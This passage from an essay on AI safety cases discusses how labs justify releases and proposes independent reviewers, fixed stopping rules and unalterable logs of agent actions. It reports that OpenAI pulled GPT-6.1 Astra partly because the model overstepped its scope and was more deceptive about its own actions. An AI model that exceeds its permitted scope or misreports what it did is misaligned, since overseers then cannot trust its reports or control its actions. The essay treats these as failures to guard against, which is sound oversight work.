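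A defender of safety cases can reply that people argue towards the conclusions they want anyway, and that a written argument at least lets critics see where it is weak. Results do sometimes stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped it partly because it overstepped its scope. The company also said the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor, in an explanation quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But outsiders can't tell from this how OpenAI decides closer cases. thezvi doubts that the company's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be a great improvement.

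The shop can make wishful arguments harder by fixing its limits and stopping rules before testing, as its plan does. It should also pay a reviewer who gains nothing from the release to look for flaws in the case for it, and let that reviewer delay the release. The reviewer needs the original logs, because a manager who wants the agent released may have left things out of the summary. OpenAI proposes a useful precaution, storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
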